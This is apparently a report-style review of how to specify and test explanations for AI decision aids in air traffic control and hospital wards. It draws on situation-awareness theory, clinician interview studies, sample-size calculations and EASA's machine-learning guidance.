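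Sanneman and Shah cite George Miller's 1956 rule that short-term memory holds seven items, give or take two, but this is a poor guide for a controller who is already keeping track of many aircraft. Christopher Wickens's multiple resource model is more useful. In this model, people have partly separate capacities for different kinds of information, such as sights and sounds. This implies that a controller who is busy on the radio can take in a line of text more easily than a spoken explanation. To check the result, they suggest measuring performance and giving people the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about how demanding a task was.

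People may also need information that the task analysis missed in order to trust a system appropriately. Sanneman and Shah want trust to match the system's real abilities, so they recommend explaining its purpose, process and performance. For a factory robot, these might be the weight it can lift, the schedule it follows, and how often it puts things in the right place. A single success rate is not enough if performance varies. In their example, a partly self-driving car has plenty of training data from highways but little from cities, so its driver needs to know where to trust it as well as how much.

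### Freezing the simulation to ask questions

Sanneman and Shah propose testing explanations with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley also devised. People do a realistic task in a simulator, which researchers freeze at random moments to ask questions drawn from the task analysis. The researchers then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation. They might ask the rover's engineer for the battery's charge, the power that the next leg will take, and whether the rover can finish that leg and still do its experiment.

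This is a much better measure than asking people whether an explanation was clear, because someone can feel well informed and be wrong. Endsley and Rodgers (1997) used such tests on real controllers in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, measuring their awareness during re-creations of operational errors.

There is also evidence that situation awareness, which SAGAT measures, predicts performance. Endsley's meta-analysis, described in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), found 47 studies in which it did. That count doesn't show how strong the link is, and Endsley had a stake in the answer, having developed both the definition of situation awareness and the test. The finding also concerns awareness of the whole situation, and an explanation of the AI contributes only part of that. Sanneman and Shah say that awareness is necessary for good performance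 but does not guarantee it, and they leave experiments on SAFE-AI to future work.

### Starting from errors in reasoning

Someone can have all the right information and still reason badly with it. *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reviews research in philosophy, psychology and medicine on how people should reason and how they actually do when hurried, tired or overconfident. It then matches four common reasoning errors with explanations that might prevent them.

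| Error | What happens | Explanation that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness bias | A patient resembles a typical case of one disease, so the doctor overlooks a better match | Typical cases of each disease, with their differences from this patient |
| Availability bias | A memorable disease seems more common than it is | How common each disease is |
| Anchoring bias | The doctor fixes on an early idea | How the same evidence bears on other diseases, and what would change the answer |
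| Confirmation bias | The doctor looks only for evidence that supports the first idea | The evidence first, and the AI's diagnosis afterwards |

The advice on confirmation bias reverses a common design, in which the system immediately gives its answer and confidence but shows the details only on request. Wang and colleagues think this design encourages people to start from the AI's conclusion and look for reasons to agree with it.

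The researchers tried their ideas in a diagnostic tool for intensive care, using a real model they had trained on patients' vital signs. Fourteen doctors, with an average of 2.9 years' experience, each spent about half an hour thinking aloud through one or two cases. Most chose not to look at the AI's diagnosis until they had formed their own. One doctor saw that the AI was right about the first patient, began with its predictions for the second, and reached the wrong diagnosis.

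That story fits the theory, but it concerns one doctor and one patient. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to see the AI's diagnosis first or last, so the study can't show how much the order matters. The doctors also wanted things the theory had not suggested. They ignored the overall patient-similarity score because they didn't trust its basis, and some wanted clinical notes and heart traces that the model had never used. For safety-critical work, the largest gap is that Wang and colleagues left wrong predictions and wrong explanations out of scope.

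### Matching the display to the expert

In the University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) is concerned that AI systems stop experts from using what they know. Experienced people often recognise a situation from a few cues and consider one response at a time, while novices compare several. If a system replaces the cues with a finished answer, experts cannot use that skill. Simkute cites expert weather forecasters who refused to use computer-generated figures because they were "too smooth", showing the main trends without the noise.

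Her framework rates expertise, risk and time pressure as high or low, giving eight combinations, each with its own design goals. For example, novices under time pressure get a marked path through the most important information, while experts with time to spare can explore the data and change the inputs to see what happens.

In Simkute's framework, a controller with two minutes to prevent a collision is an expert under high risk and high time pressure. For this combination, she recommends reducing clutter, showing one item at a time and clearly marking critical information. She also recommends slowing the decision down, for instance by requiring an extra step to open an explanation, so that people don't rely on a hasty first impression. Both recommendations are reasonable, but they conflict, and the framework has no rule for choosing between them. It also sets no thresholds for "high" and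 "low", so designers have to decide whether two minutes is a short time.

Simkute ran workshops with seven design students and 32 designers from the BBC to turn the goals into features, mostly using a story about a journalist choosing a photograph. One idea was a compulsory delay before users could accept the AI's suggestion. That might stop a newsroom from publishing a picture of the wrong president, but in air traffic control the delay could be dangerous. The workshops did not test whether the display ideas helped experts make better decisions.

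### What each framework predicts

The three frameworks lead to different predictions about displays of the same facts. Sanneman and Shah's framework implies that people who see only the AI's reasons will do badly on questions about what happens next, unless they have time to work out the answers. It gives no reason to expect the order of the facts to matter. Wang and colleagues' framework implies that changing only the order should change decisions, and that people who see the AI's answer first should agree with it more often when it is wrong. Simkute's framework implies that the same display could help a novice but hinder an expert, or work well in quiet periods but fail in busy ones.

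An experiment could support any of these predictions and refute the others. This is an advantage over frameworks that consist of headings such as who, what and how, which predict too little to be easily proved wrong.

### A constructed example: two minutes to separate two aircraft

The aircraft, AI system and figures in this example are fictitious. Flights A and B are both at 35,000 feet on converging paths. In four minutes they will be less than five nautical miles apart, which is too close unless one is at least 1,000 feet above the other. The AI proposes that A descend to 33,000 feet. It takes about a minute to instruct the pilot and start the descent, and another minute to lose the first 1,000 feet, so the controller has two minutes to decide.

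Flight C is below A at 31,000 feet. The controller has just told C's pilot by radio to climb to 33,000 feet but hasn't yet entered this in the computer, so the AI predicts that C will stay at 31,000 feet. If the controller accepts the proposal, A will descend into C's path.

The overall goal is to keep all the aircraft safely apart, and the subgoal is to separate A and B without creating a new conflict. The controller must decide whether to accept, change or reject the proposal. The team then lists what the controller needs to know and where each piece of information could come from.

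| Level | What the controller needs to know | What the display shows | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the AI proposing, and how long do I have? | "A: descend to 33,000 ft" and a countdown | The AI's output and a clock |
| Perception | What does the AI expect nearby flights to do? | "C: staying at 31,000 ft" | The AI's input data |
| Comprehension | What problem would this solve? | "A and B: under 5 miles in 4 min" | A separate flight-path calculation |
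| Comprehension | Why a descent and not a turn? | A reason, only on request | The AI's internal workings |
| Projection | What happens if I accept? | "Closest other flight: C, 2,000 ft below" | A separate flight-path calculation |

The line about C is the most valuable because the controller can compare it with information the AI doesn't have. C's radar label would not reveal the problem, since C has not started to climb and is still at 31,000 feet. A ranking of the AI's inputs would not reveal it either, because the ranking could correctly put the distance between A and B first without alerting the controller to the problem with C.

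Workload determines much of the rest of the specification. The explanation appears as text because the controller is using the radio. If the four lines on the main display take eight seconds to read and the AI makes 30 proposals an hour, the controller spends four minutes of that hour reading them, which seems tolerable. The AI shows its reason for preferring a descent to a turn only when the controller asks, because a controller can judge whether the descent is safe without knowing that reason.

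The team also borrows from Wang and colleagues by showing the conflict and C's expected level ten seconds before the proposal. This gives the controller a chance to think of a solution first, at the cost of a twelfth of the available time. It follows Simkute's advice to reduce clutter but rejects a compulsory delay before the controller can accept. The written requirement might then have four parts:

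1. Within one second of detecting a conflict, the system shall show the responsible controller which flights are involved, when they will come too close, and what it expects the nearest other flight to do. Ten seconds later, it shall show the proposed instruction, the time left, and how close any other flight would come.
2. In a simulator, 29 qualified controllers who took no part in the design shall each receive one faulty proposal among nine sound ones, without knowing which is faulty. All 29 shall reject or correct the faulty proposal before time runs out.
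3. The same controllers shall accept at least 80% of the sound proposals.
4. When engineers replay recorded traffic and alter the expected level of a nearby flight so that the original proposal would cause a conflict, the system shall change its proposal every time.

The third part is needed because controllers could catch every fault by rejecting everything. The 80% figure is a judgement that the air traffic service would have to defend, since a controller can have good reasons for preferring another solution. The fourth part checks faithfulness. The display might correctly report the level the AI received for C even though the AI ignored C, and replaying altered traffic would expose this.

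The team would run freeze-and-ask tests in separate sessions, because a question about C would alert the controller to the trap. Researchers might blank the screen and ask what the AI expects C to do, why A and B need separating, and how close C will be to A after the descent. If most controllers know C's expected level but not how close C will be to A, the designers know which line to fix.

### What the test could prove

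Suppose the team first tries the display on 20 controllers, and 18 (90%) spot the faulty proposal. Twenty people are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 68% to 99%, so almost a third of controllers might miss the fault even with the display.

The 29 in the requirement is the smallest number of controllers whose perfect score would support a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence. If each controller has a 90% chance of spotting the fault, the chance that 20 controllers would all do so is 0.9^20, or about 12%, which is too high. With 28 controllers it is about 5.2%, and with 29 it falls to 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. If all 29 succeed, either the true rate is above 90% or an event with less than a one-in-twenty chance has occurred.

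To allow one miss, the team needs 46 controllers for the same claim. With no misses, a 95% detection rate requires 59 controllers and a 99% rate requires 299, which is more than many air traffic services could spare.

Good displays can also fail this test. If the true detection rate were 95%, above the 90% target, all 29 controllers would succeed only about 23% of the time. Even at 99%, the display would fail about one test in four. A team that expects a rate only slightly above 90% should therefore plan a larger trial that allows some misses. It must choose the number of controllers in advance, because adding more until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

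A pass would support a claim only about controllers like those in the trial, facing this kind of fault in similar traffic. An error in the AI's wind data might be much harder to spot, and the team would have to test it separately. The trial's fault rate, one proposal in ten, is also far higher than anyone would accept in service. A controller who has seen a thousand good proposals in a row may check the next one less carefully than a controller who knows researchers are watching.

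Finally, the trial has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the explanation contributed, and adding a small one might not be enough. If 18 of 20 controllers caught the fault with the explanation and 15 of 20 without it, a lead at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the explanation had no effect. Larger experiments are needed to test whether explanations designed for situation awareness improve real decisions.

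### Can the AI supply the explanation?

Human-factors theory can establish what a controller needs to know, but the AI may be unable to provide it. The AI in the example might be a neural network trained on thousands of past decisions by controllers. It might recommend a descent because controllers in that airspace usually chose one, and current methods might be unable to recover that reason reliably. The display could still give a plausible explanation, such as saving fuel, that was not the actual reason.

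Freeze-and-ask tests would not reveal that an explanation is false. They compare a controller's answers with a known truth, such as an aircraft's recorded altitude. No such record exists of a neural network's reasons, and Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point about explanations in general. A controller who had memorised a false explanation would therefore get full marks. Sanneman and Shah acknowledged part of the difficulty in 2022, when they knew of no single system that could provide all three levels of explanation. They suggest reporting the quality of a system's explanations alongside its performance, but this would first require measuring how faithful those explanations are.

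A defender of the theory can reply that a list of needs shows how much depends on the AI's inner workings. In the constructed example, only one of the five needs does. A separate program can calculate where the aircraft will go, and engineers can check whether the AI uses its information about C. The team could leave out the reason for preferring a descent, or replace the neural network with a program that compares possible instructions by fixed rules and can report which rule decided. Both options are cheaper if the team finds the problem before it buys the AI.

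This is a good reply for air traffic control, where anyone can check a proposal by calculating flight paths. It is less convincing for the ward alert, because nobody can independently calculate whether a patient will deteriorate tonight. A nurse who doubts the score therefore has more need to know how the model reached it, and a task analysis might then require an explanation that no one knows how to build.

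## Frameworks derived from studies of users

Several research teams have built frameworks by asking people what they want an AI system to explain, or by watching them work. These studies have found needs that designers had overlooked, but they are less useful for deciding which of those needs a system must meet, because people ask for more explanation than they would use.

### Sorting needs by question

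Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treated each explanation need as a question a user might ask. They first worked out which questions existing XAI methods could answer, then added questions about a system's data, output and performance, which gave them nine types of question. They interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different products. The practitioners listed the questions their users asked about the AI, then discussed cards showing the nine types.

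Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) based a design process on the resulting question bank. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, they matched each type of question to explanations that might answer it. The table applies their guide to the ward alert, using invented questions.

| Type | Question about the alert | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the system score patients in general? | Its main inputs or rules |
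| Why | Why is this patient's score high? | The inputs that mattered most, or similar patients |
| Why not | Why doesn't the system rate her as stable? | What separates her from patients it rates as stable |
| What if | What if her oxygen rose to 94%? | The new score |
| How to be that | What would bring her score below the threshold? | Small changes that would do so |
| How to still be this | How far could her readings move without ending the alert? | The ranges that keep the score high |
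| Performance | How often are alerts false? | Accuracy figures and known weaknesses |
| Data | Which patients did the model learn from? | The source, size and gaps of the training data |
| Output | What should I do about a score of 8? | What the score covers and how to use it |

The practitioners reported 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine types. The rest included questions about how the system would change over time and what its terms meant. Practitioners often ranked "why" questions at the top. Many XAI methods address "what if" and the two "how to" types, but only three of the 170 questions were of these types. Questions about the output were mostly about how to use it. For example, a practitioner who worked on a supply-chain tool said users wanted the reason for a predicted delay because it determined what they did next. A phone call might fix a delay caused by a small problem,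 but not one caused by bad weather.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that all this came from one company's designers, not directly from users. The 2021 process therefore starts by collecting users' questions. The team then groups and ranks the questions, chooses explanation methods with the engineers, and repeatedly designs and tests. In the main trial, a team building a tool to predict events such as unplanned hospital admissions interviewed nine doctors and research nurses and collected 54 questions.

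The participants asked between three and 12 questions each. One who had worked extensively with AI asked 12, more than a fifth of the total. She asked four of them, about the algorithm and its training data, only after the interviewer asked what would make her comfortable using the system. The process lets teams rank question types by the number of questions, so a participant who asks 12 can count four times as much as one who asks three.

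The same participant asked whether she could adjust a patient's care. Liao and colleagues classed this as a "how to be that" question, for which their guide suggests counterfactuals. But a counterfactual describes what would change the model's prediction, and she wanted to know what would help the patient. The two can differ widely. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) describes a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A counterfactual from that model could correctly show that removing the asthma would raise the predicted risk, which is useless as medical advice.

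When a team cannot reach users, Liao and colleagues suggest using the question bank as a checklist. This is better than guessing, but the team then takes its "user needs" from IBM's designers and a list of available algorithms.

### Prototypes instead of a direct match

*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) argues against matching a stated need directly to an explanation. Designers and users often don't know what AI can provide, so they may agree on something that engineers cannot build. Direct matching also gives users no chance to react to an explanation before the team builds it.

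For one framework, researchers searched the technical literature for forms of explanation that people without technical training could follow. They chose 12, including similar examples, decision rules and the importance of each input, and put them on cards for four tasks in health, safety, finance and education. In interviews, 32 laypeople selected and sorted the cards and helped to design rough prototypes. The resulting toolkit contains the 12 forms, their strengths and weaknesses, templates, and algorithms that can produce them. Designers use the toolkit to make a prototype, then show the prototype to users and revise it as many times as they need.

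The 2021 question-driven process also ends with repeated design and testing, so the two approaches are closer than this objection suggests. EUCA shows users a prototype earlier, because the team uses its cards to find out what users need.

However, a menu of 12 forms restricts what people ask for. None of the 12 is specifically a trend over time, which clinicians repeatedly request. For safety-critical work, Jin and colleagues are also too optimistic that designers can stop worrying about technical feasibility because every form comes from an existing method. The method may produce unfaithful explanations, and designers can't detect this from a card with invented content.

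### Watching the work

*Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021) recommends fieldwork because people often forget to mention what they do routinely. In this fieldwork, researchers watch people do their jobs, ask them to think aloud, and sometimes go through recordings with them afterwards. Cabour and colleagues developed their framework alongside a study of aircraft maintenance.

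The "explanation space" has five parts. The user's understanding of the work determines what to explain, and the way they reason through the task determines why they need the explanation. The interface and the component that produces explanations determine the form. The fifth part is the AI's process. For each task, a designer specifies these five parts and when the explanation should appear.

Suppose an inspector asks for a confidence figure. A researcher watching the work might notice that the inspector keeps returning to one part because the manual doesn't make clear how much wear is acceptable. The wear limit that the AI applied to that part could then be a more useful explanation than the confidence figure. The inspector might never have asked for it, having long ago stopped noticing that the manual was unclear.

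Cabour and colleagues want teams to choose the machine-learning model after this fieldwork, so that they can pick one that can provide the explanations people need. The framework leaves out how explanations affect users, and its developers relied partly on intuition to connect its parts. Fieldwork is good evidence of what inspectors do, but not of whether these five parts lead to better explanations.

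### Twelve patterns from six paediatricians

In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) wanted explanation designs that other teams could reuse. They took 20 types of information from the literature on medical explanations, such as evidence against a diagnosis, similar cases, and the system's certainty. Six experienced Dutch paediatricians read about a fictitious seven-year-old with signs of ADHD and rated how important each type would be if an AI system agreed or disagreed with their diagnosis.

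The paediatricians wanted nearly all of the 20 pieces of information. About 80% of the median ratings were above the midpoint of the five-point scale, and every piece got the top rating from at least one paediatrician. Because the ratings gave little basis for choosing between them, the researchers designed displays for all 20, combining some to make 12 patterns. Each pattern states what "the user needs to know", shows an example display and gives reasons for the design choice where they aren't obvious.

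The certainty pattern shows why this detail is useful. The researchers first planned to show a probability, but worried that doctors would read 50% as a random guess, or assume that any figure below 50% meant another diagnosis was more likely. They switched to a five-step scale in words, which is closer to how a colleague might express doubt.

The same six doctors then rated the 12 displays, mostly favourably, and none wanted any further information. They did not use the displays to diagnose patients. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues warn against showing everything at once, since too much detail can make clinicians rely too heavily on a system, and they recommend measuring behaviour with a working prototype. Until someone does, the claim that users need this information rests mostly on doctors' ratings of its importance.

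### What clinicians asked for in 2026

In two recent studies, researchers interviewed clinicians about alerts like the one on the ward. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) spoke to seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The interviews included a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger an early warning score. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw the results of two explanation methods. Each method gave three main factors, and the two sets partly or wholly disagreed.

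Ten of the 14 participants wanted information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs. Nine wanted context such as medical history, and seven wanted explanations to be short and optional. Six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. Participants often considered explanations unnecessary for allocating beds, ordering routine blood tests or giving pain relief, but saw more use for them in complicated cases, for instance when pneumonia might be confused with another lung disease.

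Rahman and colleagues also conclude that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do, and that the need fades as people get used to a system. Both conclusions are plausible but rest on little evidence. Only two participants linked the need for explanations to experience, and the remark quoted in support came from a senior nurse talking about junior colleagues. Only three of the 14 participants had worked for less than ten years. Each clinician gave one interview about a prototype, so the claim that the need fades is a prediction. The six Dutch paediatricians made a similar prediction about themselves.

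In a German study, *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed three explanations of one prediction to 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist. The system estimated the risk that a patient's heart failure was about to get much worse. The explanations were a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a short rule based on two blood values.

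Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the bar chart first, mostly because they could read it quickly. Ten ranked the rule last. Many experienced clinicians said they already knew what it contained, though one thought it would help outside their own specialty. Eight wanted to combine explanations. One cardiologist suggested the chart for routine follow-ups and the counterfactuals for complex decisions.

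Both studies found problems that a designer could easily miss. One cardiologist said a risk of 83% meant little unless they knew how much it had risen. Others wanted normal ranges beside the blood values. Six of the 15 participants first read the table of counterfactuals as a series of measurements over time, a mistake that could be dangerous on a ward. Some pointed out that a doctor reading the table might give a transfusion just because the model linked higher haemoglobin to lower risk.

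Some user requests conflict with keeping explanations faithful to the model. Staff in Australia saw little point in an alert that gave length of stay as a reason, because they already knew that long stays bring complications. Rahman and colleagues recommend emphasizing vital signs instead. But if length of stay was the main reason for the score, leaving it out would mislead the nurse about how the model works. A better design might show the trend in vital signs as clinical information and separately note that the score depends mostly on length of stay.

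### Why stated wishes are unreliable

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do in an imagined situation and what they do in a real one. Economists often find it in surveys, where people offer to pay more for something than they will when they have to spend their own money. Interviews about explanations have the same weakness. A doctor in a quiet conference room can easily ask for similar cases, but reading about them during a night shift takes time away from patients.

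People also tend to say yes to whatever an interviewer offers, particularly if refusing seems rude or ignorant. Obaidi and colleagues' "why-not mentality" is one form of this. The interviewer can add to the pressure, and in the German study one of the two interviewers had helped develop the prototype.

The published figures contain some signs of yes-saying, although none of these studies was designed to measure it. One of the six Dutch paediatricians did not find the display of the system's performance understandable, yet all six rated it important or very important. In the German study, 12 of the 15 participants said the counterfactuals helped them understand the prediction. Six had initially misread the table, so at least three people misread it and still said the counterfactuals helped. But the paediatrician may have wanted the information in another form, and the German participants may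 have understood the table once someone corrected them.

In the German study, nine of the 15 participants also made positive comments when asked what the SHAP chart revealed about the accuracy of the prediction. But SHAP values do not measure whether a prediction is right, and a wrong prediction can have a sensible chart.

Yes-saying might also explain why studies have produced different results. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite interviews in which doctors wanted fuller explanations when an AI system contradicted them. The Dutch paediatricians gave similar ratings whether or not the system agreed with them. Contradiction may have made no difference to them, but their ratings were already so high that there was little room for an increase.

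### From a wish to a requirement

Small interview studies are much better at finding needs than at measuring how common they are. If one in five clinicians has a need and would mention it, the chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen clinicians mentions it is 1 − 0.8^15, or about 96%. But if all six interviewees want something, the true share could still be as low as 61% at 95% confidence, because 0.61^6 is about 5%. These calculations assume random samples, but both 2026 studies recruited largely through professional contacts.

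Even a common request may not lead to a clear requirement. Clinicians often ask how certain a system is. One of the Australian doctors suggested confidence intervals, the Dutch team preferred words, and IBM's practitioners repeatedly dismissed confidence scores because users couldn't tell what to do with them. All three responses are reasonable, so the hospital still has to choose among them.

In the question-driven process, the interviewer follows up by asking why the person wants to know and what a good answer would look like. A nurse asking about an alert might reply that she is deciding whether to call a doctor. The hospital could then require the alert to state how many similar alerts turned out to be real, and check that figure against its records. It could also run a simulation to test whether nurses make better decisions when they see the figure. If they don't, the hospital has good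 reason to leave it out, even if many people asked for it.

Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a fuller procedure. A requirements engineer identifies the people concerned, records what each needs and why, and establishes a common vocabulary. The engineer then negotiates the requirements, validates them, and sorts them by the people they serve. The negotiation is the most valuable step because the engineer must consider what to do if an explanation is impossible, which a list of what people want does not address. This is a position paper and does not test the procedure on a project.

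Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues offer a way to prioritise the explanations users want by separating the minimum that doctors need from what would support trust and from the ideal. Doctors used general anaesthetics for many years without knowing exactly how they worked, because they understood the risks and benefits. Similarly, a doctor may not need to understand the mathematics of a skin-cancer model but must know that it works only on good photographs. Few people may ask for this warning, so a hospital that ranked requirements by popularity could leave it out.

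### Observation, prototypes and an AI that makes mistakes

Observation reduces reliance on imagined needs because researchers see what people look up, whom they ask and what they ignore. However, people may work more carefully when a researcher is watching, and observation can't show how they would use an AI system that doesn't exist yet. A prototype can partly show this, especially if using an explanation takes time or effort. For example, researchers could let nurses choose which explanations to open while a simulated shift continues, and record their choices.

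Few teams that develop explainable AI for hospitals have published studies that combine these methods. For their 2025 review, *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support*, Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues screened more than 1,200 papers and found only 11 eligible studies. Four had involved clinicians before the design began, two of them with just two participants. A team that consults two clinicians has only a 36% chance of hearing about a need that one in five clinicians has. Four other studies focused on testing explanation techniques with users, so by the review's classification, none did both. The review covered only hospital tools still in development, and Van Dort and colleagues note that some teams may have consulted users without publishing it.

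Even a good prototype can mislead if its predictions are always right. Rahman and colleagues used only correct predictions, and clinicians weren't much concerned when the two explanation methods disagreed, as long as the prediction was accurate. A nurse on a real ward doesn't know whether a prediction is accurate, and most of the alerts she sees may be false. Conflicting explanations might matter a great deal to her, because either one could be her only clue that an alert is false.

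Both 2026 teams recommend using harder cases in future studies. Rahman and colleagues suggest plausible predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect, and Haas and colleagues suggest several examples per method, including unusual ones. A hospital could go further by giving nurses a realistic mixture of true and false alerts, and some deteriorating patients the system misses. Researchers would record each nurse's decision and what she looked at first, and only then ask what else she had needed.

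This would give much better evidence of what nurses need, but it would not show that meeting those needs makes patients safer. Showing that requires comparing staff who have the explanation with staff who don't, because nurses who catch a false alert may have ignored the display and relied on the patient's appearance, while those who miss one may have been convinced by an explanation they had asked for. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* found little systematic analysis of how explanations affect real clinical decisions.

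## What regulators and standards require of explanations

A company deploying an AI system in a hospital ward or control room has to satisfy a regulator as well as its users. Laws, guidance and standards show which parts of an explanation someone must specify, regardless of what users request or researchers recommend. A requirement is not evidence that an explanation will help, since a regulator can require something nobody has tested. Aviation has unusually detailed guidance on explanations, and much of it would also make sense in hospitals.

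### Two kinds of explainability in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA may refer to it when approving individual projects. Nine of its 19 explainability objectives mainly serve developers, certification authorities and accident investigators, and the other ten concern end users such as pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers.

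Developers must list everyone besides the end users who needs an explanation and describe what each needs. These explanations should at least help connect outputs to inputs, find remaining bias and check for unintended behaviour. The developer then picks methods for explaining the whole model or a single output. For networks that process images, EASA mentions saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the output, but it calls these suggestions illustrative because research is still changing. The system must also estimate its confidence and monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within the ranges the developer specified.

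Accident investigators mostly get a recording, which must let them reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and find any point at which the AI and the operator stopped cooperating properly. This may require recording voices or images of a workstation, and a system on an aircraft needs memory that survives a crash. An authority can check this by asking engineers to reconstruct a test flight from the recording. But a record of inputs and outputs doesn't show why the network produced those outputs, so investigators may still need an explanation method.

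### Ten objectives for the end user

The table applies the ten operational objectives to a hypothetical case in which a controller has two minutes to separate flights A and B, and the AI doesn't know that flight C is about to climb.

| Objective | What the developer should do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out what explanation each task-related output needs | The proposed descent needs one, but the countdown doesn't |
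| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | "C: staying at 31,000 ft" |
| EXP-12 | Give users what they need to judge the output | The level the AI expects C to keep |
| EXP-13 | Suit the detail to the task, situation, expertise and trust | Four short lines |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the detail, if the system allows customisation | An option to list more nearby flights |
| EXP-15 | Decide when explanations appear | The conflict first, the proposal ten seconds later |
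| EXP-16 | Provide more on request | Why a descent and not a turn |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid | A test of whether the AI uses C's expected level |
| EXP-18 | Train users to respond to warnings about inputs and confidence | A procedure for unfamiliar traffic patterns |
| EXP-19 | Warn users of unsafe operating conditions in time to act | A message that the traffic is outside the AI's limits |

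EASA defines a relevant explanation as one that lets its reader assess whether the AI's decision or action is appropriate. This is a higher standard than being understandable or popular, and a ranking of the AI's inputs would not meet it for flight C. EASA suggests six kinds of content: the AI's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its usual reasoning, the features of the situation it considered, any trade-offs it made, and the sources of its data. Sources matter when, for example, two pilots are relying on different weather data. These are only examples, so a developer can leave any of them out.

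EASA expects experienced users to need less detail than novices, and wants explanations to be brief when time is limited. It also suggests that people who trust the system may accept less detail, and that those who don't may ask for more. This is probably true, but using it as a design rule would be dangerous, because a controller who trusts the AI too much is the one who most needs the line about flight C. It would be safer to show everyone the information that exposes errors and let users adjust the rest.

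Explanation starts before the operation, with training that gives people knowledge to help them interpret the system's behaviour later. EASA calls this "latent explainability". During operation, the system should tell users about an action beforehand if it affects what they are doing. For example, an AI should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs.

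For urgent situations, EASA recommends concise explanations in its guidance on detail, but in its guidance on timing it sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and would provide one afterwards. Either approach can be right, depending on how much time the user has. A pilot who has to obey a collision warning within seconds can't read an explanation, but a controller with two minutes can read four lines. The developer has to decide which case applies.

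EASA gives its validity objective, EXP-17, a single sentence. For six of the ten objectives, it describes an anticipated means of compliance, which is a way for developers to show they have met the objective, but it describes none for EXP-17. Developers therefore get the least help with this objective, although it is the closest to faithfulness, which is the hardest property to check.

### How the AI's authority changes the requirement

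EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. A Level 1A system adds to the information people already use, for instance by pointing out nearby aircraft, and needs no new kind of operational explanation. A Level 1B system helps with a decision, such as where to divert a flight, so its user needs explanations to judge the advice. The AI in the two-minute example is Level 1B because the controller makes the decision.

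At Level 2A, the AI makes some decisions itself under a fixed division of work, and people need to know what it has decided and done. At Level 2B, a virtual co-pilot might divide the work with a human pilot as circumstances change. EASA wants such a system to argue for a better plan when it identifies one, and to respond properly if the pilot rejects it. A person supervising a Level 3A system steps in only when necessary and needs enough information to decide whether to override it. Level 3B systems have no end user, so they need no operational explanation, though developers and investigators still need explanations for their own work.

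EASA acknowledges that even a Level 1A system, which has little authority, can be safety-critical. One of its Level 1A examples is a tool that uses AI to check an aircraft's climb for conflicts with other traffic. If the tool wrongly reports that the way is clear, the controller may approve the climb with nothing on the display to prompt a second look. EASA deals with this danger mainly by setting stricter development requirements for more critical systems. It also initially refuses to allow AI in the parts of a system that need the highest levels of assurance. These measures work if testing finds the faults, but they give the controller no extra help in catching those that remain.

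### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA is turning this guidance into rules. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and divide it into a general framework and changes to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 for three months of consultation. It describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act.

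According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post on a drone regulation site, EASA's proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. It includes operational explainability in a specification on human-centred design, along with shared situation awareness and error management. It also rules out systems that keep learning in service, which makes explanations easier to check because tests done before approval still apply until the developer updates the model.

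In Issue 02, EASA treats over-reliance as an ethical issue and asks developers to ensure that a system carries "no risk" of creating it, which no experiment could demonstrate. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show the agency moving over-reliance to human factors. This change may also matter, because developers could then measure how often people accept bad advice.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. These limits would leave little room for Level 2 systems that make decisions themselves. They would also require far more insight into a network's reasoning than EASA's objectives do, since a developer can meet many of those objectives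 by reporting goals, data sources and expected traffic.

Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. It would connect the general framework to existing rules, and the terms of reference list 17 regulations or groups of rules that may need changing, including those on controllers' licences. EASA (2026) listed the first proposal but not the second in a September 2026 summary of its work for other countries' regulators. EASA (2026) also consulted until August on Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and further AI techniques. Developers therefore have detailed guidance and a draft framework, but no finished rules for a particular cockpit or control room.

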